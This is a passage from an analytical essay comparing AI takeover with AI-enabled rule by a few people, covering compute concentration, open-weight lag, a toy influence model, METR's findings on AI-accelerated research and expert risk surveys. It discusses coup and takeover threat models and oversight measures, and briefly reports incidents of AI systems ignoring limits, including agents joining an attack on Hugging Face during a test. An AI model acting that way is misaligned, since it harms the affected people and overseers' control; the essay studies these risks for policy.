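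Dividing AI compute among five owners protects people less from a government than from a company. All five are subject to American law, so a president who wanted to control most of the world's AI compute would have only one country's companies to deal with. The companies could challenge him in court, but that would help only if officials still obeyed the courts.

The cost of joining this group is rising fast, beyond what a university or a small country can spend. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

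### How quickly others catch up

The models spread much faster than the chips. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can easily take it back. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete.

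*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon owns far more compute than most of its rivals, so compute alone doesn't guarantee the best model. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, though one test is weak evidence of general ability. The French company Mistral released the weights of its own large model the same week.

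In the spring of 2026, no single company was clearly ahead among closed models either. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another, so measurement error could account for their order. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were competing from China. A group that tried to use its AI to seize power would therefore face several rivals with systems almost as good.

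The average lag may understate the advantage that matters in a coup. Barry found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). These comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any stronger system that a company keeps for itself.

A four-month lag also matters more when progress is faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that speed, a group four months behind would be missing about 40 months of progress at today's pace. In a war, that could leave it without a defence against a new weapon.

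### The same model with unequal compute

Even without any lag, two groups with the same model could have very unequal power. Suppose a government with a million chips and a human rights organisation with a thousand both run the best open-weight model, and each chip supports ten copies. The government can have ten million copies read every citizen's messages, draft laws and plan arrests, while the organisation has ten thousand to examine what the government does. The government can also use its spare chips to improve its model, which may soon be better than the organisation's.

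But the organisation might need only one copy to find proof of an illegal order, and ten million copies couldn't suppress that proof once newspapers had printed it. Access to a good model helps the weaker side most when it needs to find or explain something. It helps less when the stronger side can win by doing more of the same thing, as in surveillance or drone production.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li give an economic version of this objection to open models in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025). Openness may fail to spread power if using a model, or profiting from it, depends on capital. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so its price tends towards zero, and most of its value goes to those with the scale to exploit it. They propose that journalists, researchers and others who produce information bargain collectively with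 AI companies over its use.

Such a group would regain something like the power to strike, because its members could refuse to supply new data. But a company that has already trained a good model can keep running it without their help. The group could therefore bargain more effectively with a firm that needs a steady supply of news than with a ruler who needs obedient drones.

If the United States and China have similar AI, neither can easily rule the world, but a small group could still rule within each country. The rivalry could even help such a group, since a leader can argue that keeping up with the enemy requires central control of AI. People inside a country are better protected when courts, opposition parties, companies and local governments all have capable AI systems and enough compute to use them.

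### Extreme inequality or domination

Writers classify rule by a few people in different ways. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) discuss AI's effects on political power and wealth together, under "power and inequality", and consider it unclear whether society will become more or less equal. Under this grouping, an AI-enabled dictatorship is the most extreme case of AI magnifying the differences between people, with a human still in charge. A human ruler leaves some hope of change, because he can die, quarrel with his allies or be persuaded.

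Grey and Segerie put more weight on what happens to everyone else. They list power concentration among the systemic risks that gradually undermine human agency, and they class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction. It makes little difference to people living under such a regime whether the drones overhead pursue their own goal or follow the president's orders.

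The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Clarke and Whittlestone also name a totalitarian regime that persists for an extremely long time as one of the worst things AI could bring about. The question is when inequality becomes domination. Suppose a party controls 80 of the 100 most important decisions but could lose them all at the next election. That is an ordinary inequality of power. If the party then automates the police and cancels the election, it may still control the same 80 decisions, but nobody can take them back. So a measure of inequality could stay the same even as most people lose their agency.

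This case doesn't fit neatly into Grey and Segerie's categories. A slow concentration of power through the market is a systemic risk, but a coup is deliberate and looks more like misuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the problem by calling it "human takeover", in parallel with takeover by AI. That name makes clear that people are responsible, but it could suggest a sudden event, and a leader might instead take power through years of small, legal steps.

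### What each label implies for prevention

If rule by a few is extreme inequality, the obvious remedies are taxes, competition law, wider access to AI and collective bargaining, all of which rely on a government that still answers to its people. Such a government can adjust them as gaps appear, without predicting exactly where power will concentrate. A ruler who no longer needs anyone's support might hand out a generous basic income and still leave people with no say in anything, including whether the payments continue.

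If rule by a few people through AI is domination, people have to prevent it beforehand, because they won't be able to correct it later. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several bodies to share control over powerful AI, so that no official or chief executive can direct it alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. These measures have drawbacks even if nobody attempts a coup. For example, an army that needs three signatures to change its AI's instructions will respond more slowly to an attack.

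People who take "domination" to mean only domination by AI may also choose the wrong remedy, since a perfectly aligned AI army would faithfully serve a dictator who controlled it. Better alignment could even make a coup more tempting. Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons and will have few loyal humans to watch over it, so a plotter who suspects that the AI might keep power for itself has a good reason not to try.

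The same alignment techniques could also produce systems that reliably refuse unlawful orders. But someone has to decide whose intentions a system will serve and what it must refuse, and that is a political decision that technical progress can't settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the view that the future depends on alignment alone.

Measures to prevent an AI takeover can conflict with measures to prevent rule by a few people. A government that fears losing control of AI may want only a few closely guarded projects, which are easier to monitor but give a small group exclusive access. Releasing model weights to everyone spreads access, but nobody can then recall a dangerous system. One compromise is to have few projects with many overseers. For instance, a national AI project could record every instruction its systems receive and let judges and opposition parties read the record.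 That would work only if the overseers had the expertise to understand the record and the authority to stop any misuse they found.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts advancing very rapidly. While several companies and countries might still come out ahead, each has a selfish reason to limit what the winner can do. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has much less reason to sign an agreement.

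## What decides between the outcomes

Fast progress in AI could leave rivals very little time to agree on sharing power. Speed is one of five conditions that affect both how much influence people keep and how they divide it.

| Condition | Effect on people's total influence | Effect on how people share it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves faster | Lowers it, because people have less time to find and fix faults | Makes it more unequal, because a lead of a few months is worth more |
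| AI systems follow human wishes | Raises it | Depends on whose wishes they follow |
| Institutions still need people | Raises it | Makes it more equal, because workers and soldiers can refuse |
| Many people control AI | Mixed, because there are more checks but also more careless owners | Makes it more equal |
| People can undo mistakes | Makes losses temporary | Makes gaps temporary, if those who fell behind can demand a change |

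Speed matters because people and institutions don't speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the discoveries and events of the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be as if technology had advanced at its normal rate while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

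Slow progress in AI makes domination by AI less likely, because it gives people time to correct AI systems and pass laws. But some people could still pull steadily ahead of others for decades. Slow progress therefore makes it more likely that people stay in charge and the differences between them grow, unless they use the extra time to share the gains.

Whether people can undo mistakes determines how much the other conditions matter in the long run. Delegation to AI needn't be permanent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, but keeping the legal right to reverse it may not be enough. A country could give air traffic control to an AI system and keep the legal right to switch it off. But if the last trained controllers had retired and no rival system existed, switching it off would ground every plane.

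### An illustration with 100 people

The model below is invented and uses made-up numbers to show how obedience, the need for people and the spread of control combine.

In a simple model, the 10 most influential of 100 people start with half of all influence. AI then takes over a share *s* of the consequential work, and people do the rest. A share *a* of the AI's work follows human wishes. Of that part, a share *c* serves the top 10, and the rest serves the other 90. The top 10 also keep half of the influence from the work people still do.

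All people: (1 − s) + sa

Top 10: 0.5(1 − s) + sac

Other 90: 0.5(1 − s) + sa(1 − c)

Suppose the top 10 people and the other 90 each start with half of all influence. AI then takes over 60% of the work, 95% of the AI's work follows human wishes, and 80% of that portion serves the top 10. The 40% of work that people still do gives each group 20 points of influence. The AI work that follows human wishes adds 57 points, of which the top 10 get 45.6 and the other 90 get 11.4. The other 90 therefore hold 31.4% of all influence, down from 50%.

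| Case | s | a | c | All people | Top 10 | Other 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | – | – | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Amplification | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 97% | 65.6% | 31.4% |
| Domination by AI | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Rule by a few through AI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95.3% | 90.9% | 4.3% |

Under rule by a few, people as a whole hold 95.3% of all influence, but the 90 do worse than in any other outcome. What they get from AI depends on a × (1 − c), which is AI's obedience multiplied by the 90's share in control. This product is 0.02 when AI mostly disobeys and 0.019 when it mostly serves the top 10. The 90 therefore gain little from AI unless it is obedient and they have a share in controlling it.

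The best remedy therefore differs between the cases. Under rule by a few, perfectly obedient AI would raise the influence of the 90 only from 4.3% to 4.4%, but if half of the obedient work served them, they would have 47.6%. When AI mostly disobeys, having half of the obedient work serve them would raise their influence only from 6.8% to 9.5%, while raising obedience to 95% would give them 22.1%.

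The work that people still do guarantees the 90 a minimum share of all influence. When AI does 60% of the work, that share is 20%, however the AI behaves, but when AI does 95%, the minimum falls to 2.5%. The need for human work therefore protects people against both disobedient AI and a small group of owners.

The model simplifies how influence works. It treats the top 10 as a single group, although they may fight among themselves. It gives them exactly half of the influence from human work, although people who lose their jobs to AI might also lose influence over the remaining work. And it counts all disobedient AI work as an equal loss, so an AI system that reorganises a warehouse against its owner's wishes counts the same as one that attacks people.

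The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't account for how fast things change or whether people can undo mistakes. If the 90 can vote in a government that spreads control of AI, their share may stay at 4.3% only until the next election. Without that power, even a share of 31.4% may keep shrinking. The three shares aren't independent in practice, because a change in who controls AI can affect how carefully it is built.

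### How division could lead to domination

Careful testing is more likely to lose a company its lead when rivals are close behind. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company six months ahead can test for four months and stay in front, but one that is a week ahead would lose its lead after a week of testing, which gives it a reason to test less.

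An agreement that everyone will wait could solve this, but each company would need to know that the others were keeping to it, and rivalry makes that hard to check. METR published an assessment of Anthropic's progress in November, after Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but an agreement to slow down would need companies to show one another this kind of evidence.

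Harari's two dangers are connected, because division between people can lead to all of them losing control of AI. If companies and countries rush because they distrust and fear one another, they may build systems that obey none of them.

Inequality could have a similar effect through politics. Rich AI companies can spend money to block rules that would slow them down, including rules that protect their own owners from an AI takeover. In October 2025, the industry was backing super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, hoping for favourable regulation. The cryptocurrency industry had done the same with a super PAC called Fairshake. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that Fairshake's influence came mostly from marketing, and that evidence that it swung elections is weak. Such a group may not need to swing elections, since a politician who believes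 it can may drop a bill without a fight. Transformer also points out that voters are worried about AI and want it regulated, which gives politicians a reason to resist the industry's pressure.

Rivalry can also protect people, because several powers of similar strength can stop any one of them from ruling the rest. In the illustration, suppose competition reduces the top 10's share of obedient AI work from 98% to 80%. The other 90 then hold about 21% of the influence instead of 4.3%. They would be worse off only if haste made AI so unreliable that less than about 10% of its work followed human wishes. But this calculation leaves out what the disobedient systems might do, and a few more points of influence would not make up for a takeover that kills people.

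The kind of rivalry matters. Competing companies and governments could keep one another in check without racing as recklessly if the companies let outsiders inspect their work and the governments warned each other about accidents.

### How fast AI is improving

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few remained that could show its limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

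The later Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half of the time is little evidence of reliability, and that the measure covers only software. An employer who has to check every result and redo half of them still needs people who can do the work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimated the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time when AI companies use them for their own research. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's 80% figure for Mythos Preview was 4 hours. Forecasts based on newer models' general test scores are higher still, at 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

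Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for that, the forecasts are three or four times too high. Real tasks are also messier, with unclear instructions and no automatic way to check the answer. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so 16 minutes is approximate.

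Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two figures are comparable, progress has sped up by about 17%, much less than a doubling.

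### How much AI contributes to AI research

Progress could speed up far more through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each model helps build the next. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time for safety checks. If a company needs two months to check a model, checking takes up a third of a six-month release cycle but two-thirds of a three-month one.

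The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. By that estimate, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

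The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses of the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's speedup came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

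Outsiders also have trouble seeing the acceleration for themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on models that only Anthropic can use and on evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

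In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but both results could be true. If AI makes half of a research project 12 times faster but can't speed up the other half, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this finding.

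On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Companies' judgements on this subject need outside checks. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions about AI research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

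OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of this rise may be due to changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents, rather than to better models. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. More research activity also doesn't prove that science is moving faster, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

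People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

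AI agents have done less well when working alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 for each run. People had already made the training 33 times faster, with each further 1% costing an estimated $2,500. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. Agents were better value than people only on budgets of at most about $3,300. Newer models may do better, but the result fits METR's finding that AI has so far sped up research mainly by assisting people.

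### Whether people are needed, and whom AI serves

Even OpenAI's staff, who use agents constantly, still need colleagues. In a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent said a team would give up 40% of its people to keep its best coding agents for three months. But the question was hypothetical and concerned the company's own product, and OpenAI has been adding people where it considers them most important. The documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through new hiring. In the wider economy, employment has kept growing even in the jobs most exposed to AI, though young workers in those jobs have done badly.

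Control of AI is spread unevenly. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, but five American companies own most of the computing power. If METR is right about the pace of progress at Anthropic, a four-month lag behind Anthropic now represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

Obedience is harder to measure. The incidents of 2026 show that AI systems sometimes ignore their limits, but researchers often choose test situations where they expect trouble, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all AI work follows human wishes. There is no standard measure of how easily people can undo mistakes either. Researchers could start by measuring how long it takes to notice a mistake, such as OpenAI's week-long delay after the attack on Hugging Face.

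### Efforts to slow down together

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for the whole industry to slow down, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. He asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

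Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. These are good reasons not to treat the delay as proof of restraint. The blog accepts that there probably was a delay, since Anthropic had already told investors about one and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. A shared measure would make such promises easier to check, though companies would still have to report their figures honestly. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text after their initial training, and has proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone can track the pace.

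The United States and China agreed to less at a summit in late September, where they promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They didn't announce when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

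In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, for instance when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to make concessions. A working channel would help both governments contain an accident sooner, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

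## What experts and the public expect, and why they disagree

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists how much harm they expected from 24 risks by 2030. The list included misaligned AI, power concentration, inequality and loss of human agency, so the answers allow a rough comparison between the prediction that AI will dominate humanity and the prediction that it will magnify the differences between people.

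The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's answers and anonymous reasons, and can then change their answers. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual, in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future in which companies and governments make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce them. The chance of catastrophe in this table is the average number of points they gave to the catastrophic level.

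| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power concentration | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 68 | 17% | 7% |

With mitigation, inequality and unemployment stood at 11%, and loss of human agency at between 5% and 10%.

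The panel therefore didn't clearly favour either prediction. Without mitigation, the estimated risk from power concentration is only about one percentage point higher than that from misaligned AI, and its margin of error runs from 12% to 25%. The experts expected mitigation to remove nearly half of the risk from misaligned AI but only about two-fifths of the risk from power concentration. One of them explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and technical safeguards won't change that. That makes sense, but the difference is small, and each expert had to imagine what sensible, affordable mitigation would involve.

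### What the categories mix together

Saeri and colleagues define power concentration to include both a few people gaining control through AI and an unfair division of its benefits. A president with an army of drones would count, and so would a software company that made its owners extremely rich. One expert noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, had grown to 38% of its value and were now mainly AI companies. This is good evidence that wealth is concentrated, but it doesn't show that everyone else has lost the ability to tax or regulate those companies.

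Loss of human agency is just as broad. One expert wrote about people who use chatbots as therapists and about suicides linked to that use. Another feared that millions of AI agents would interact in ways nobody intended, while society depended on them too much to switch them off. Both comments support the same rating, though the first describes a loss of individual agency and the second a loss of collective agency. The five-year horizon also suits sudden disasters better than gradual disempowerment, which might take decades.

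Some experts expected the two predictions to come true together. One imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies. The users would gradually lose their ability to think critically, and the owners would gain influence over them.

### Why 18% is not a forecast of takeover

In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like rights and the environment. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example.

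The financial threshold is easy to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society was flourishing. Another thought AI-assisted fraud already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. A rich country could recover from either loss, so the 11% for inequality and unemployment is not the chance of a permanent underclass.

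The figure for misaligned AI is not the chance of a takeover either. Carlsmith thought people would probably keep or recover control even if the damage were ten times the panel's threshold. The scale also puts very different outcomes at the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The percentages are also averages of personal beliefs, and nobody has been able to check them against events. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days, we can count how many were wet, but we have no such record for AI catastrophes. An average can also hide a split. If 90 of 100 experts said 8% and the other ten said 98%, the average would be 17%, a figure that none of them believed. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes,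 and that estimates for misaligned AI and power concentration were especially hard to calibrate because neither has a historical record.

People who study a danger may also worry about it more than others do. The experts rated only their own fields, and some had nominated themselves for the study. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event that kills about 800 million people. Much of the gap is due to this difference in definition, so it doesn't show that either group is wrong.

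The figures also shouldn't be combined, because the risks aren't independent. A single coup carried out with AI weapons, for example, could count under several of them. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined chance.

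### Who suffers and who should act

The experts agreed more about who would be hurt. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave most of the responsibility for prevention to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert explained that members of the public lack the agency and leverage to reduce the risks themselves.

They assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing power or data. That is odd if the worry is power concentration, since the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute can refuse to rent it out. Part of the reason may be that the category combines firms that sell data with firms that own data centres, which have much more control over AI.

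Responsibility for lost jobs was more controversial. One expert compared chatbot makers to solar cell manufacturers, who don't owe coal miners new work. On this view, employers, unions and governments should look after the people chatbots replace. Better statistics on job losses wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe one another. Other disagreements about AI may be easier to settle with evidence, if we can find out which assumptions are behind them.

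### Breaking arguments into premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the exact points where arguments about AI diverge. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, often two or three hours long, from April 2018 to March 2026. The interviews contained 1,943 conclusions about the risks of AI.

They used language models to break each argument into five kinds of premise. An invented argument about customer support shows the difference:

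- Fact: chatbots can already answer most customers' questions.
- Forecast: by 2030, they will handle complaints as well.
- Cause: when support becomes cheaper, companies employ fewer people to provide it.
- Definition: unpaid work at home doesn't count as a job.
- Value: mass unemployment is bad even if everyone has enough money.

The models also filled in premises that the speaker seemed to rely on but never stated. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic. Two conclusions counted as a disagreement only if one person couldn't consistently hold both. By that test, 82% of the pairs on existential risk disagreed, compared with 37% on employment. So many optimists and pessimists who seem to disagree about jobs could both be right.

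For each real disagreement, the models searched for conflicting premises. They labeled a conflict "root" if it didn't depend on another, and "derivative" if resolving another conflict would remove it.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In one episode, LeCun, who is sceptical about an AI takeover, argued that progress will be gradual and compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades. In another, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, compared doing so to building a perpetual motion machine. He said permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, while the system kept changing itself.

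Koçak and colleagues traced seven disagreements to three questions. The first is whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is whether well-behaved AI systems can stop rogue ones, as LeCun thinks, or whether some failures would leave no second chance, as Yampolskiy thinks. The third is whether history is a useful guide. People have usually found ways to counter the dangers of new technologies, but perhaps only because they survived their early mistakes.

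The other four disagreements, including the one about jet engines and perpetual motion, all depend on how fast AI will advance. Neither man thinks human extinction would be acceptable, so they don't disagree about values.

The attack on Hugging Face gives both LeCun and Yampolskiy some support. People did regain control, as LeCun would expect. But more than half of the agents joined in, so having other AI systems around didn't prevent the attack. Those agents were all taking a test for the same company, though, while LeCun is thinking of many systems with different owners. The attack was also far too small to test Yampolskiy's claim about failures that leave no second chance.

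### Causes, forecasts and values

Across all the pairs, the roots were divided as follows, in rounded figures.

| What the root disagreement is about | Existential risk | Employment | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitions | 4% | 0% | 10% |

On existential risk, causes (40.1%) and forecasts (25.7%) make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. On employment, forecasts account for 47.8%, mostly because people disagree about whether AI will create new jobs as earlier technologies did. Speakers on both topics cited many facts but seldom disputed them. On existential risk, facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots of disagreement.

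Values mattered much more in arguments about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda thinks chatbots can reduce loneliness. She and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman could accept the same measurements and still disagree, because Huberman prefers real human contact even if a chatbot makes people feel better. Relatively few speakers took part in this debate, so its percentages are less certain.

Some arguments about inequality are also about values. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about cause and effect, including whether the gains will spread without government help. But they also disagree about what society owes people who lose out from a change that is good on average, and even perfect data on wages couldn't settle that.

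If most disagreement about takeover concerns causes and forecasts, evidence should eventually reduce it. However, Koçak and colleagues cite a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and hardly converged, even though they too found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Forecasts about the next few years can be checked soon, but the most direct test of whether people could recover from a takeover would require one to happen.

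### Who fears what on the podcast

Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence could eliminate humanity, while only four argued that the real risk of AI is that it amplifies existing social and economic harms, such as fraud, bias and inequality. These counts cover only arguments about existential risk, so they don't show that fear of takeover is three times as common. Someone who talked about inequality as an economic problem would appear under employment instead.

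The labels can also mislead. Koçak and colleagues counted the four speakers as optimists because they doubted that AI threatened humanity's existence, though they were not very positive about its effects. Eight speakers who blamed human misuse rather than AI acting on its own also counted as optimists, but seven who feared that a few organisations or governments would use AI to control everyone else counted as pessimists. The last two groups both worry about what people will do with AI and could support the same laws against its misuse.

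### What one podcast can show

Fridman chooses the guests, and many of them work in technology. He rarely interviews low-paid workers or people denied loans by an algorithm about their fears. The interviews also span eight years of rapid change. Dalio spoke in episode 54, long before ChatGPT, and Altman in episode 367, after its release. Comparing their arguments is useful, but Dalio might make a different argument today.

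Language models did most of the coding. Two models worked separately on each step and a third made the final decision. To check the first stage, two doctoral students reviewed 200 arguments that the models had extracted, and accepted 196 without reservation. But the students worked from model-written summaries, and they didn't review the later step that the percentages depend on, in which the models decided which premises clashed and why.

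Causal claims and forecasts can be hard to tell apart. LeCun's claim that good AI systems will be available to fight rogue ones is classified as causal, but it is also a prediction. So the finding that causes and forecasts together dominate the debate is more reliable than the exact split between them.

The figures may also understate the importance of values, because speakers left more than 40% of the value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues answer that the project ran for months, which gave hidden values ample time to emerge, and still found mostly claims about causes and forecasts. That reply is good for existential risk but less convincing for the choice between fighting takeover and fighting inequality, since their method compares optimists and pessimists about one risk at a time. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about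 which danger deserves more money.

### What the public expects

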